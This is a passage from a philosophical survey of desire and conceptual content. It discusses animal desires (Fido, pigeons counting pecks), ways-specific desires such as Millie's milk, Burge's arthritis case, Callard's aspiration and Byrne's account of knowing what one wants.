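Laurence and Margolis reply that the comparison with animals proves less than it appears to. A dog looking at a mobile phone surely lacks the concept of a mobile phone, but its experience might involve simpler concepts, such as silver, shiny and rectangular. They argue that it is a mistake to infer that a perception involved no concepts just because a later belief brings in new ones. Similarly, Fido, the dog who digs for a bone, may lack the concept of a bone but have a concept of hard things that smell of meat. His desire would then be conceptual, though its concepts would differ from ours.

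### Whether a state without concepts can be a reason

McDowell's main objection to nonconceptual content is about reasons. Suppose Nora says she believes that her cup is yellow because of how it looks. She is giving her reason for the belief, whereas if she said that a drug had caused it, she would only be reporting a cause. McDowell holds that a rational thinker must be able to examine the relation between her experience and her belief, and that only states with conceptual content can be related in that way.

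In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, a reply published in 2000, Heck accepted that experiences are reasons for beliefs but denied that everything that plays a part in reasoning must be conceptual. Peacocke explains how this could work using a figure that can look like either a square or a regular diamond. It looks symmetrical about the lines that bisect its sides when it looks like a square, and about the lines that bisect its angles when it looks like a diamond. A child can see it either way without any concept of symmetry or of an angle. But only the first way of seeing it makes it reasonable for her to judge "That's a square", because part of having the concept of a square is being ready to apply it to things that look that way.

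According to Peacocke, she can also examine her reason by asking herself, "Is its looking that way a reason to think that it's square?" Her thought contains a concept, which she expresses with "that way", but the way of looking she is thinking about need not itself be conceptual. McDowell therefore seems to confuse the claim that we can think about our experiences with the claim that our experiences are made of concepts.

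The dispute matters for desire because desires are reasons for action. On McDowell's view, a nonconceptual thirst could get Nora out of her chair but could not be her reason for getting up, whereas on Peacocke's view it could be. She can think "I want this to stop" without being able to say much about what "this" is. Fido presumably can't reflect on his thirst at all, but Peacocke's view still allows it to be his reason for acting, since Peacocke holds that a creature can respond rationally to its experience without reflecting on it.

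### A different kind of content or a different kind of state

Heck also distinguished two claims that earlier writers had treated as one. The state view is that someone can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content. The content view is that perceptions have a different kind of content from beliefs. The state view doesn't settle what kind of content perceptions have, so someone who holds it can say that a dog and its owner have perceptions with the same content, but that only the owner could also believe it.

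Alex Byrne and Jeff Speaks have both argued that the usual evidence supports only the state view. The woman with the paint chips may have lacked a concept of the shade she saw, but it doesn't follow that her experience had a content nobody could believe. If she later acquired the concept, she might believe that same content.

Speaks finds the same gap in an argument from another of Peacocke's papers, which he reconstructs as follows:

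1. Animals have no concepts.
2. So the contents of animals' perceptions are nonconceptual.
3. Animals and human beings have perceptions with the same kind of content.
4. So the contents of human perceptions are nonconceptual.

If "nonconceptual" means "different in kind from the contents of beliefs", the second step doesn't follow from the first. If it means "not grasped by the perceiver", the second step follows but the conclusion doesn't, because people might grasp contents that animals don't.

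Bermúdez replied in 2007 that the state view doesn't explain why believing something should require concepts if perceiving the same thing does not. A difference in content would be a natural explanation. One could say instead that belief plays a different role in the mind, but then we would need to know why that role requires concepts. Pointing out that perceptions have a conscious feel doesn't help either, since it isn't clear why a state without one should require concepts.

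Josefa Toribio argued in 2008 that the state view implies the content view. She reasoned that a statement of content must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, and that this depends on what the creature can do. A creature without concepts therefore cannot be in a state with conceptual content. The argument depends on the demand for faithfulness, which Stalnaker rejects.

Another argument appeals to the structure of mental representations. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, defends Heck's use of cognitive maps, the representations that people and animals use to find their way around. Unlike a sentence, a cognitive map of central Edinburgh, for example, has no single correct division into parts, and nothing counts as its negation. Toribio thinks that if we ascribe content to explain behaviour, such differences in structure are evidence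 of differences in content. But cognitive maps may not have the structure of maps. Carruthers points out that one might consist of sentences giving the distance and direction from each landmark to the next, plus a mechanism for working out new routes.

If the state view holds for desire, Fido could want something that we can specify only with concepts he lacks, and an English sentence might still state the content of his desire perfectly. If the content view also holds, there may be no such sentence.

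### Contents as sets of possible situations

On Stalnaker's theory, all content is nonconceptual. He identifies the content of a state with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The content of Nora's desire for tea is the set of worlds in which she gets tea. A set of worlds is not built out of concepts, and Nora doesn't need to know what a possible world is to want tea.

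This seems to suit animals well. A Toronto dissertation, *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), recommends Stalnaker's theory for cases where no human sentence accurately expresses what an animal thinks. If Fido would be satisfied by real bones and good fakes, but not by a whale's ear bones, there is a set of worlds containing just the outcomes that would satisfy him, even though English has no word for what those outcomes have in common.

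The first section described one problem with the theory that contents are sets of worlds, which is that it makes wanting water and wanting H2O the same desire. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck describes another. Someone who believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs bark will tend to conclude that Fido barks, and human thinkers come close to meeting the generality constraint. We should expect both patterns if contents have parts, because the same parts turn up in different thoughts, but they need some other explanation if contents are sets of worlds. Stalnaker could look for one in how the brain represents things, but then content would no longer explain some of what we wanted it to explain.

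The theory also makes it hard to say what is special about demanding desires. The worlds in which a gazelle escapes this lion form a set, and so do the worlds in which it lives for another ten years. Neither set contains a concept of the future. So if the gazelle can't want to live for another ten years, the reason must lie in what it takes to have that desire. Someone who accepts Stalnaker's account of content can still explain the difference by adopting the state view and holding that some desires require concepts even though their contents contain none.

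### Thirst and craving

The Stanford entry treats both belief and desire as the standard examples of states with conceptual content. But its main example is a belief about a parked car, and thirst might not have conceptual content even if that belief does.

One reason to treat desires and beliefs alike is that they have to work together. In his review of Bermúdez's 2003 book *Thinking without Words*, Carruthers describes a basic pattern of practical reasoning in which an agent wants P, believes that P will come about if she does Q, and so intends to do Q. The same P appears in the desire and in the belief. If Nora's desire had one kind of content and her belief another, it would be unclear how they fit together. A defender of nonconceptual desire could say that an animal's beliefs are nonconceptual too, so they still match its desires. For people, she could extend Peacocke's account and say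 that a nonconceptual thirst can make it rational to act on a conceptual belief about where the water is. Or she could keep to the state view, on which the desire and the belief can have the same content.

Thirst seems to be the best candidate for a desire with nonconceptual content. A newborn baby cries when it hasn't been fed and settles when it gets milk, though it probably has no concept of milk or of drinking. One might object that the baby only has an unpleasant sensation, and that it acquires a desire later, when it learns what relieves the sensation. This objection is harder to sustain for a thirsty dog that finds its bowl empty and goes to the pond. The dog goes there because it is thirsty and knows about the pond, and common sense expects a desire to combine with knowledge in this way.

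Thirst is different from the mechanism that produces it. Cells in the brain respond to the concentration of the blood and help to bring on thirst when it gets too high. We could describe this mechanism as having the goal of keeping the concentration within certain limits, and Nora doesn't need the concept of concentration for it to work. But the mechanism, like early vision, is largely cut off from her beliefs. The comparison shows that there could be nonconceptual goals inside Nora, but not that she has any nonconceptual desires.

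An adult's thirst is a less clear case than a baby's. Nora has the concept of water, so *nonconceptual* may need a slightly different definition. A post on the Brains blog, *Yes, We Can*, proposes that a nonconceptual state is one that a person can be in without exercising the relevant concepts, whether or not she has them. By that definition, Nora's thirst could be of the same kind as the baby's. Her desire to buy a bottle of water before her train leaves is of a different kind, because she exercises concepts in deciding to buy it.

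The argument from fineness of grain is harder to make about desire than about perception. Suppose a man craves the exact taste of a soup his grandmother used to make, but can't describe it and doesn't know what was in it. McDowell's "that shade" relies on a sample being present, and the man has no sample of the soup, so he may seem to want something for which he has no concept. But Diana Raffman and others have pointed out that people remember shades much less finely than they perceive them, and memory for tastes is probably limited too. If he would be equally happy with any of several similar soups, his desire is less specific than he thinks. The best evidence for a very specific desire would be that he rejects one soup after another, then stops looking as soon as he tastes the right one. Even then, a conceptualist could say that he had a concept of the taste all along, namely his ability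 to recognize it.

### Bermúdez's way of finding the content

*Thinking without Words* gives a method for saying what creatures without language believe and want. In the chapter *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Toward an Ontology*, Bermúdez identifies the content of a desire with its satisfaction condition and the content of a belief with its utility condition, which is roughly what would have to be true for actions based on the belief to satisfy the creature's desires. If Fido wants a bone and digs by the fence, the content of his belief is whatever has to be true for digging there to get him one.

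The approach goes back to a 1927 remark by Frank Ramsey about a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey suggested that the chicken's belief that the caterpillars are poisonous consists in its avoiding them because of those experiences. The chicken does not need the concept of poison. But the method works only if we can find out what the creature wants without first knowing what it believes. Otherwise we face the same circularity that Stalnaker did.

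One way to identify what an animal desires is to find the outcome that both makes the desire go away and makes the animal more likely to act the same way next time. Bertrand Russell held a view like this with only the first condition, and Wittgenstein objected that if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, it would follow that he had wanted the punch. The second condition rules out such cases, since a dog will dig again if digging gets it a bone but not if digging gets it a kick. This test gives thirst and hunger fairly definite satisfaction conditions without crediting the animal with any particular concept.

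Such a test still leaves open how the animal thinks of what it wants. Bermúdez concedes in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation* (2003) that a creature can apprehend one state of affairs in many ways. Some of these ways lead to different behaviour. A rat that has learned to turn right for food might be heading for a place or just repeating a turn, and we can find out which by starting it from the opposite side of the maze. When behaviour doesn't differ, the method identifies only the outcome the animal wants, which is about as much as Armstrong's transparent reports gave.

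Carruthers thinks Bermúdez is right to ascribe thoughts to animals but sets the standard for decisions too high. Bermúdez requires that a creature choose an action because of its consequences. Carruthers's counterexample is the Tunisian desert ant, which can wander in zigzags for up to a hundred metres across featureless ground, find food and head straight back to its nest. On the next trip it goes directly to the food. It can't have learned this route by reward, since it has never taken it before. Carruthers thinks the ant has information about where things are, which combines with different goals, such as foraging or going home. He adds that people often do no more than this. When he wants a cold beer and knows there is one in the fridge, he walks there without thinking that walking will cause him to have a beer.

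If this is right, simple desires are extremely common among animals. The ant is a doubtful case because it may be too much like a clever machine, and Starzak and Newen would want to know how many different things it can do with its information. But a bird choosing between two stores of food does seem to be deciding which one to go to.

### What pigeons do with numbers

Jacob Beck argues that some nonconceptual content is more like thought than like perception or thirst. His evidence comes from tasks in which animals respond to quantities. Pigeons can learn to peck one key after making 50 pecks and a different key after making fewer. They do well when the smaller number is far below 50 and much worse as it gets close. Rats that have to press a lever a certain number of times get the number roughly right, and their errors grow with the size of the target. Animals judge durations in a similar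 way, as do people who have no time to count.

In all these cases, how well the animal tells two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Psychologists explain this by supposing that the animal represents a quantity with an inner magnitude, called an analogue magnitude representation, that grows with the quantity, much as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. The inner magnitude for a given quantity varies a little from one occasion to the next, so the animal confuses quantities that are proportionally close.

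Beck argued in 2012 that such representations violate the generality constraint. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a pigeon can tell two numbers apart only if the smaller is at most nine-tenths of the larger:

- It can represent that 40 pecks are fewer than 50, since 40/50 = 0.8.
- It can represent that 49 pecks are fewer than 60, since 49/60 is about 0.82.
- It cannot represent that 49 pecks are fewer than 50, since 49/50 = 0.98.

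If the first two were thoughts built from concepts, the pigeon would have the concepts of 49, 50 and being fewer. It could then combine them to think that 49 is fewer than 50, which it seems unable to do.

The numbers can't be sorted into groups that each share one representation. With the same threshold, the pigeon can't tell 42 from 46, or 46 from 50, but it can tell 42 from 50. If it had one representation for 42 and 46 and one for 46 and 50, it would have one for all three, and couldn't tell 42 from 50. So we can't deny that a combination is missing by saying that the pigeon has one representation for both 49 and 50.

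Another reply is that the pigeon could think that 49 is fewer than 50, but noise in its brain prevents it from showing this. People can't tell 49 dots from 50 at a glance either, and they can certainly have this thought. But people have a second way of representing numbers, which they show by counting. If a pigeon has no second way, it is unclear what would count as evidence that it has the thought.

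The most serious reply is that pigeons do have concepts and that the constraint is too strict. Heck mentions Beck's earlier work as a reason to doubt that concepts must combine without restriction. A pigeon that treats 50 pecks differently from 35 has some concept of quantity by the least demanding standard. I don't see how the experiments could settle whether this counts as a concept, since both sides agree about what the pigeon can do.

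Beck's account would also explain why Stich could not find words for what animals believe. Anyone who understands "40 is fewer than 50" and "49 is fewer than 60" can understand "49 is fewer than 50". A pigeon cannot recombine its thoughts in all these ways, so when we use such a sentence to report what it thinks, we credit it with abilities that it lacks. Saying "about 50" doesn't help, because we can recombine that phrase as freely as any other. The problem remains even if we call the pigeon's representations concepts, because our concepts still would not match them.

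We can still describe a pigeon's thoughts in another way, for example by drawing a curve that shows how likely it is to confuse each number with 50. The curve isn't a translation, and the pigeon couldn't understand it, but someone who accepts nonconceptual content doesn't require that it could. We could also use such a curve to describe a desire. A hungry pigeon that picks the larger of two piles of grain seems to want more grain, and its errors show how much larger a pile must be before the difference matters to it.

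### How demanding a nonconceptual desire can be

Zero-crossings show that a state can be nonconceptual even when describing it takes an advanced concept. So the definition of nonconceptual content does not limit it to simple things. It is harder to say whether an agent that lacks the concepts of the self or the distant future could still use representations of them to pursue what it wants.

The best-developed theory of nonconceptual content helps little with this. Peacocke specifies what someone sees by describing ways of filling the space around her. For each point, he gives its distance and direction from her body, whether there is a surface there and, if so, the surface's colour, texture and slant. Her experience is correct if the space is filled in one of those ways. Bermúdez adapted this idea to describe what a creature wants. Fido's desire might be satisfied when the space in front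 of his jaws contains a surface of the right shape, hardness and smell. That is a fairly precise account of wanting a bone, and it doesn't use Fido's concepts. But an arrangement of surfaces around Fido's body does not distinguish a bone that belongs to him from one that doesn't, or his puppy from another just like it.

Analogue magnitudes can also represent time. An animal that prefers food after a short delay to food after a long one is sensitive to a difference between two future outcomes. It could be representing the length of the wait, as a pigeon represents a number of pecks, without any concept of tomorrow as a day when other things will also happen.

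Peacocke himself thinks that nonconceptual content has limits. He imagines a creature that can find out about itself only through perception, memory and a mental map. It could represent that it is in front of a lake, or that there is a wood behind it, but not that it rolled over four times while asleep, or that there were times in its life of which it knows nothing. To represent those things, it would have to think of itself as something about which there are truths it can't discover with the means it now has, which he thinks requires concepts.

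If he is right, such a creature could want to be at the lake, because it could perceive itself to be there. It would be much harder to explain how it could want something for itself that it could never notice, such as being well thought of after its death.

In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, a later chapter of his book, Bermúdez also argues that a creature can think about a thought only if it has a sentence to represent that thought. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes has a desire about a desire, so on this view she needs language to have it. An animal without language might still recognize that another animal wants a particular thing, such as a piece of fruit, but not that it wants a certain situation to come about. Carruthers objects that Bermúdez has shown at most that we need language to reflect consciously on our own thoughts. He adds that some people who have lost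 language through brain damage can still work out what others think. If those patients can think about thoughts without sentences, the smoker may not need sentences to want to be rid of her craving, though she would still need some way to represent the craving as her own.

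## When a desire asks for more than the person can say

People who can talk also leave out a good deal when they say what they want. Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, describes Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. If she catches a poisoned minnow, she has caught a fish but hasn't got what she wanted, which was something edible and big enough for a meal. It is still true that she wants to catch a fish. Beliefs are different, because if Fiona believes that she has caught a fish, the minnow is enough to make her belief true.

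The example casts doubt on the common principle that someone who wants p has a desire that is satisfied if p comes about, no matter how, and not otherwise. If the principle is false, even a true and sincere statement of what someone wants may not specify exactly what would satisfy her. To learn what would satisfy Fiona, an observer would have to find out which outcomes she accepts, much as he would with Fido, although he can also ask her.

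### The argument from spoiled milk

A defender of the principle could say that Fiona did get what she wanted and is disappointed for some other reason. Grant and Phillips-Brown therefore argue from what people are disposed to do, without relying on intuitions about when they get what they want. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She believes that she can't get any other milk. Nothing stands between her and the refrigerator, yet she doesn't drink it. The argument runs:

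1. If Millie has a desire that drinking milk of any kind would satisfy, she is disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes that this would result in her drinking milk.
4. So Millie wants to drink milk but has no desire that drinking milk of any kind would satisfy.

The first step applies the general principle that people are disposed to satisfy their desires. Millie is disposed to drink milk in some ways but not others, so the satisfaction conditions of her desire must make the same distinction. Grant and Phillips-Brown call such conditions "ways-specific".

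Their argument is also a problem for Stalnaker's dispositional account of desire. The account implies that Millie doesn't want milk, because she isn't disposed to drink the only milk she believes she can get. Stalnaker could accept this and say that she wants only fresh milk, but then an ordinary remark about milk would be false.

A comparison from Grant and Phillips-Brown suggests that ordinary speakers would count Millie's statement that she wants milk as true, rather than as loose speech that is strictly false. Two guests at a party in London each say that they live in Paris. Brigitte really lives in Issy-les-Moulineaux, just outside the city, so she has to take her statement back if somebody presses her. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, so he could have been more precise but has nothing to take back. Millie seems to be like Yannick, because she can agree that she wants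 fresh milk without withdrawing her statement that she wants milk. The comparison isn't perfect, since we can't always drop a qualification from a desire. For example, someone who wants to die quickly may not want to die.

David Braun, who defends the principle, has tried two replies to Fara. Farokhi Kakesh (2023) sets out and rejects both in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*. Braun's first reply is that people can say something false while asserting something true. If a teacher tells her seminar "I want everyone to arrive on time", her words literally mean that she wants this of every human being, but she asserts only that she wants it of her students. Fiona might likewise say falsely that she wants to catch a fish, while truly asserting that she wants to catch one big enough to eat. But the teacher would back down if someone insisted on the literal meaning of "everyone", whereas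 Fiona has no need to.

Braun's second reply is that people like Fiona have two desires. Farokhi Kakesh illustrates this with the example of Jamie, who wants a Persian rug for his living room and gets one from his mother that is meant to hang on a wall. Jamie can't have a Persian rug for his living room without having a Persian rug, so on reflection he also wants simply to have a Persian rug. The wall-hanging satisfies this more general desire, but Jamie is still dissatisfied because he has no rug for his living room.

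Farokhi Kakesh objects that people's feelings are a poor guide to whether they have got what they wanted. A blindfolded man may feel satisfied by something that tastes like chocolate cake but isn't. That is true, but Braun can make his point without appealing to feelings, by saying that the gift satisfies one of Jamie's desires but not the other. A better objection is that someone who really wanted any kind of Persian rug would be somewhat inclined to get a wall-hanging, even if he knew he could never use it in the living room. Braun could answer that Jamie wants a rug only as a means, and that nobody pursues a means once it is useless. But then Jamie's desire for the means already excludes some ways of getting it, which is what Fara and her allies claim.

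One could also defend the principle by saying that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but her other desires stop her. Other desires do sometimes stop people in this way. Portia, for example, would love a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her financially. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that Portia sees something attractive in the car, while Millie sees nothing attractive in sour, lumpy milk.

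They add a case with no contrary desire. Trina's neighbour has put up a full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*, and Trina wants to have a tree planted by the end of the day to hide it. The only trees she can get are bonsais. If somebody offers to plant one for her, at no cost or trouble, she doesn't mind either way. Although she wants a tree and has nothing against a bonsai, she does nothing to get one planted.

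Some people work hard to make their names live on after they die. They know they won't be around to enjoy it, and they may get no pleasure from the attempt, so the prospect of feeling satisfied can't be what moves them. This answers another possible objection, that people are disposed to make themselves feel satisfied rather than to satisfy particular desires.

Farokhi Kakesh defends the principle by distinguishing two readings of "Jamie wants a Persian rug". The sentence might mean that Jamie has a particular rug in mind, or that any Persian rug would do. The second reading is false, so the unwanted gift doesn't show that a desire can remain unsatisfied when its content comes true. Farokhi Kakesh says the same of Millie, who was never talking about spoiled milk.

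But Jamie may have no particular rug in mind, so Farokhi Kakesh stretches the first reading to include a particular type of rug. The content of Jamie's desire is then more specific than his words, as Fara said. Grant and Phillips-Brown can agree that a desire's full content gives its satisfaction conditions, since they leave open whether the sentence or the content is incomplete. The remaining dispute is mostly about how the word "wants" works. On either view, Jamie's mother would have needed more than his words to choose the right rug.

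### Where the unstated conditions belong

Farokhi Kakesh imagines questioning Jamie further, asking whether he would accept a stolen rug or one that gave his family a fatal skin disease. Jamie would refuse both, and the questions could go on indefinitely. If every such exclusion is part of the content of his desire, then Jamie could never finish describing what he wants, and much of the description would concern things that have never crossed his mind.

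It seems more natural to assign some of these conditions to other desires. Jamie wants his family to stay healthy, which would make him refuse an infectious sofa too. But the requirement that the rug suit his living room comes from his reason for wanting a rug. So we could ask whether a person applies a condition to many things or only to the thing he says he wants. This won't settle every case. Millie, for example, dislikes sour things in general, but spoiled milk also lacks everything she likes about milk.

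The answer matters less for Jamie than it would for Fido. Jamie has the concepts of theft and disease, and he can add a condition as soon as somebody raises it. On Stalnaker's theory, his desire can exclude the disease even if he has never thought of it, because none of the situations that would satisfy him is one in which the rug makes his family ill. So Jamie, Fiona, Millie and Trina give incomplete reports of their desires, but we have no reason to think they want anything they lack the concepts to describe.

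Suppose Derek wants to swim when the moon rises, on the unstated condition that he still wants to then. By moonrise he has lost interest, so he doesn't swim. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley hold that this doesn't frustrate his earlier desire, because his loss of interest cancelled it. On their view, every desire is directed at both an object and a condition. If Derek had to represent the condition, he would need concepts of his own desires and of the future just to want a swim this evening. The same would be true of many other ordinary desires, such as wanting a beer later.

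Farokhi Kakesh holds instead that the evening frustrates Derek's earlier desire but not Derek himself, since he no longer cares. But even if McDaniel and Bradley are right that the desire lapsed, Derek needn't have represented that it might lapse. A dog can scratch at the door and then lose interest in going out, though it presumably has no thoughts about its own desires.

A report of a desire can be true even if it uses a concept that the agent lacks. *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* gives a fast-food example to explain a reading of such reports that the linguist Janet Fodor identified in 1979. Jules has eaten a burger with a slice of pineapple and yellow hibiscus sauce, and now craves another like it. Suppose these toppings are exactly what make something a Big Kahuna burger, although Jules has never heard the name. He has no particular burger in mind and doesn't think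 of what he wants as a Big Kahuna burger, but it is true that he wants one.

The paper adds a restriction, which it describes as controversial. The features that make something a member of the kind must also explain why the agent wants it. This would repair a defect in Armstrong's transparent reports, which allowed us to say that Fido wanted something from the butcher. The restriction rules this out, because where the bone was sold doesn't explain why Fido wants it. But we may also have to stop saying that Fido wants a bone, because what makes something a bone is its place in a skeleton, and Fido wants it for its smell and hardness.

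Jules's desire is not demanding, because we can specify it faithfully by describing the taste he craves. The name of the burger is only a shorter way to report it. The same goes for more impressive descriptions. If actions were right exactly when they maximized pleasure, someone who enjoyed maximizing pleasure would, on this reading, want to do what is right, even if he had never thought about morality.

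### Words that a person only partly understands

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge held that the patient's belief had been about arthritis all along, even though he partly misunderstood the word. Burge then imagined a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. A man there could have the same body and history as the first patient and say the same words, but his belief would be about a different condition and could be true.

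Suppose a woman who shares the first patient's misunderstanding wants a cure for her arthritis. If Burge is right, only a treatment for her joints would satisfy this desire. A drug that removed just the ache in her thigh would satisfy her separate desire for that ache to stop. A woman in the other community could feel and behave exactly the same way but want a cure for the wider condition. An observer couldn't discover the difference by studying the two women alone, because it depends on how other people use the word.

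The patient can truthfully say "I want a cure for my arthritis," but if she tried to explain what arthritis is, she would describe the wrong disease. Her desire is still about arthritis because she defers to people in her linguistic community who know what the word means. Burge thinks such partial understanding is enough to have a concept. If he is right, the conceptual constraint allows us to use the concept of arthritis to state what she wants, even though her doctors have most of the knowledge behind it.

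The patient responds to the doctor by concluding that she was wrong about her thigh. This counts against the objection that she has her own concept, which covers aches in the thigh, and has merely attached the wrong word to it. If she had meant something different by "arthritis", she could have replied that she and the doctor were talking about different things.

But deference is a less reliable guide to desire than to belief. Imagine a man who says he wants to maximize his biological fitness, because he thinks the phrase means having a strong heart. A biologist explains that it has to do with how many descendants he leaves, and he answers that he doesn't want that at all. If he had spent years avoiding having children, it is hard to believe that he wanted descendants until he heard the explanation. By contrast, the patient still wants her arthritis cured after the doctor corrects her. So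 if a person keeps a desire after learning what a borrowed word means, that is some evidence that the word expresses what she wants.

Fido can't borrow a concept in this way. He shares no words with anyone, so he can't use one while leaving its meaning to people who know more. A vet's knowledge of bones doesn't make Fido's desire more precise. A puppy might learn from its mother which things to chew, and its desires would change as a result, but we would have no reason to say it had been wrong about what it wanted before.

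This affects Stich's comparison between Fido and a person who knows as little about bones. If Burge is right, such a person might have beliefs and desires about bones just by using the word and accepting correction. A child who is excited that her uncle is coming can have the concept of an uncle in this way long before she can define it. The patient's desire is therefore more plausibly demanding than Fiona's, because part of what would satisfy the patient depends on a concept she could not spell out. But the patient's case doesn't support the idea that a speechless animal could have such a desire.

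### Wanting to love music before one does

Someone who wants to learn to love music can't leave the loving to somebody else, the way a patient can leave it to doctors to know what arthritis is. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) describes Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He isn't trying to relax or to seem sophisticated. He could say that he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, but Callard thinks his words would have "a hollow ring", because he does not yet appreciate that value.

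Callard calls what Bill is doing aspiration. She contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person changes to serve something she already values. Callard gave up being a vegetarian on a visit to relatives in Hungary because she wanted to be a good guest. She already cared about hospitality, so she could see what she would gain by learning to enjoy meat. But when she decided to study classics, she could have said little more than that she hoped for a fulfilling life.

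In *Aspiration*, Callard discusses a student who has to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains that this student can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get from her music class. Yet she differs from a classmate who only wants a good grade, because she would reject any shortcut that left her no closer to appreciating music. Callard credits her with a "proleptic" reason, which reflects both what appeals to her now, such as the chocolate or the grade, and what she would care about if she became the person she is trying to be. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that we can't derive such a reason from the student's present desires.

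In *The Retrieval of Ethics*, Talbot Brewer calls an activity dialectical if its value is unclear at first and becomes clearer as a person engages in it. His examples include friendship, philosophy and the appreciation of art. A beginner in philosophy has only a vague sense of what is good about it, but her first clumsy attempts improve her understanding, which changes what she counts as doing it well. Brewer found the pattern in Christian writers such as Augustine, who longed for a God they could never fully comprehend. On this model, someone might be unable to say exactly what she wants even after a lifetime of getting closer to it.

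Brewer holds that the object of such a desire is the activity or person that attracts us, not a state of affairs to be brought about. A reviewer of the book objects that it then becomes hard to see how anything could fulfil or thwart the desire. Writing a philosophy paper fulfils a desire to write the paper, but nothing in particular seems to fulfil a love of philosophy. If the objection is right, such a desire may have no satisfaction conditions at all, rather than ones too complicated to state. The reviewer suggests that love of an ideal gives rise to more ordinary desires, each with a definite end. Once Bill loves music, for example, he might want to hear a certain quartet tonight.

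Katsafanas doubts that aspiration calls for a special kind of reason. He used to detest running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he got fitter, running became easier, and he discovered new things to enjoy about it, until he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to continue at every stage, though those reasons changed. The music student has ordinary reasons too. She can say that music seems valuable, that she would like to understand why, and that people she respects love it.

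Katsafanas also thinks that whether the student's understanding of her goal counts as defective depends on how much we require, since people seldom understand their goals completely. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard makes the student too ignorant. If the student enrolled because some piece of music moved her, she already grasps part of its value, and this partial grasp can explain why she wants more. She also doesn't need a detailed idea of her goal to aim at it. A person can want to help others as a doctor without knowing what doctors do each day.

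These replies suggest a second-hand desire, in which Bill wants to get out of music whatever his music-loving friends get out of it. Bill can state this desire himself, using only concepts he has. What he wants may be quite specific, even though he couldn't describe it in any other way. Alternatively, his desire may be vague, so that several ways of enjoying music would satisfy it.

Bill's desire to come to love music requires concepts of himself, his future and what he will care about. But he has those concepts, and he can state the desire correctly by saying "I want to learn to love music." A dog might grow fond of the sound of a piano, but it could hardly set out to do so.

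It is harder to show that Bill already wants the particular value he will later find in music. Callard expects critics to say that an early, weak appreciation explains everything he does, and she replies that such appreciation is too unsteady to support the whole project. To strengthen her case, she turns to college students, who can't be like well-informed shoppers because they go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting. This is a good argument that people try to acquire values they don't yet have, but it doesn't show that their first desires are already for those values. A new student could truthfully say only that she wants to find out what is worth wanting.

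We might learn more about what Bill wants by offering him substitutes. Suppose a pill would make symphonies as pleasant to him as a warm bath. If he refused it because his friends seem to hear something more in music, we would know that he wanted more than pleasure. But he would refuse it for the same reason if he had only the second-hand desire, so his refusal wouldn't support Callard's account over her critics'.

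Even if Bill came to love Schubert and said that this was what he had been looking for, he could still be wrong. The man who craved his grandmother's soup could compare a new soup with his memory of hers, but Bill has only his dim early impressions, and his desire may have changed while he was listening. Farokhi Kakesh makes a similar point about Jamie, who might be happy with a rug in a different pattern because he has given up his old desire and formed a new one.

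Bill may be no better at explaining himself once he does love Schubert. Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, points out that we often come to value something by experiencing it, and then can't fully communicate our reasons to someone who hasn't had the experience. But by then Bill can play a recording and say he wants to hear more music like that, so his desire can be about something he has heard, even if he never finds the words for it.

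## How well people know what they want

The woman who resents her colleague, but sincerely talks about budgets when she votes against his projects, could easily say "I want him to fail." If she does want that, she has a desire she could state but doesn't know about. Knowing how people ordinarily find out what they want helps explain how this could happen.

People usually know what they want without effort. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne describes an office worker, Jim, who wants a cup of tea. To find out whether his officemate Pam wants coffee, Jim has to ask her or watch her, but he knows that he wants tea without observing himself. Byrne calls this peculiar access: Jim has a way of finding out what he wants that nobody else can use. Privileged access is Byrne's term for the further claim that this way is more reliable than the ways other people have to use. It probably is for tea, since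 Jim will drink a cup if one is available and be visibly satisfied. But if Jim said that he wanted to run the company, or to stay single forever, people might reasonably doubt it. So the envious woman could have peculiar access to her desires and still be a poor authority on this one.

### Asking what is worth wanting

Gareth Evans observed that people answer questions about their beliefs by looking at the world. If somebody asks Jim whether he believes it is raining, he considers whether it is raining. Richard Moran extends the idea to other attitudes. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, explains Moran's view with the fear of unemployment. On this view, a rational person who wonders whether she fears unemployment asks instead whether it is to be feared. If she decides that it is, she comes to fear it and knows that she does. Someone who wonders whether she wants something likewise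 asks whether it is to be desired.

Moran allows that a person can have desires she can't find in this way. She may accept her therapist's claim that she wants revenge, although she sees no reason to want it. On Moran's view, she knows about her desire only as another person might, and it remains alien to her. But he treats such cases as exceptions, and holds that someone who doesn't know what she wants has ordinarily failed to make up her mind.

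Byrne turns the idea into a rule. A companion asks him whether he wants to go to the Indian restaurant across the street or the sushi bar across town, and he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey. His first attempt at the rule is that if doing something is the best option, you should believe that you want to do it. This fails in both directions. He may want sushi as well, even if the Indian restaurant is slightly better. And he may go to the Indian restaurant without wanting to, because his tedious companion would otherwise take offence and refuse to publish his poetry. So he replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant, choice or excellent:

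- If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

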